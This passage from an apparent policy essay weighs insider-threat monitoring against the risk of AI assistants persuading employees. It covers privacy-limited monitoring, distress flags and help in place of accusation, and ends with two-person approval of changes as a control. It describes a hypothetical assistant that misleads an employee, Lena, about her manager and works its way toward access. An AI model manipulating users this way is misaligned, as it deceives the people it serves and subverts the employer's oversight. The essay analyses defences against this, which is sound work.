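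Limits on monitoring would reduce these drawbacks. A company could monitor only its own assistants, tell staff it does so, and look for improper requests by the AI instead of signs of unhappiness in the user. It could hide the user's name until a reviewer had a specific reason to ask for it. Such a program would miss persuasion on private phones and any persuaded employee whose assistant had said nothing obviously improper.

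### Help instead of accusation

Program managers can object to this arithmetic because indicators are meant to prompt a closer look, not an accusation, and, where someone is in trouble, an offer of help that could take them off the critical pathway. If a flag leads only to a kind conversation with a manager, 50,000 flags may include thousands of people who needed one, and the program will have done some good even if it never finds an insider.

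This reply is strong when the warning sign is distress. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users, about 700 people in a workforce of a million would show signs of a possible mental health emergency in a given week, or 70 for each of the 10 hypothetical insiders. Helping them would be worthwhile in itself, and it might also leave fewer people whom an AI could win over through loneliness.

But employees would have less reason to accept help from the office that can take away their clearance than from a doctor or counsellor who reported to security staff only when there was a serious danger. With that separation, security staff would learn less about troubled employees, but some loss of information is necessary if those employees are to come forward.

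This kind of help would also do little for Lena, who was not unhappy. She needed someone to tell her that the assistant's account of her manager was misleading. Immediate correction worked in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. A company could offer something similar by giving staff an easy way to check an assistant's claims with someone who knows the facts. Nobody has tested whether this would work after months of persuasion.

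Lena's employer could also have stopped her without picking her out. If its software had blocked any change without a second reviewer's approval, the assistant would have had to persuade two people, and the second might have asked why the assistant needed the access.
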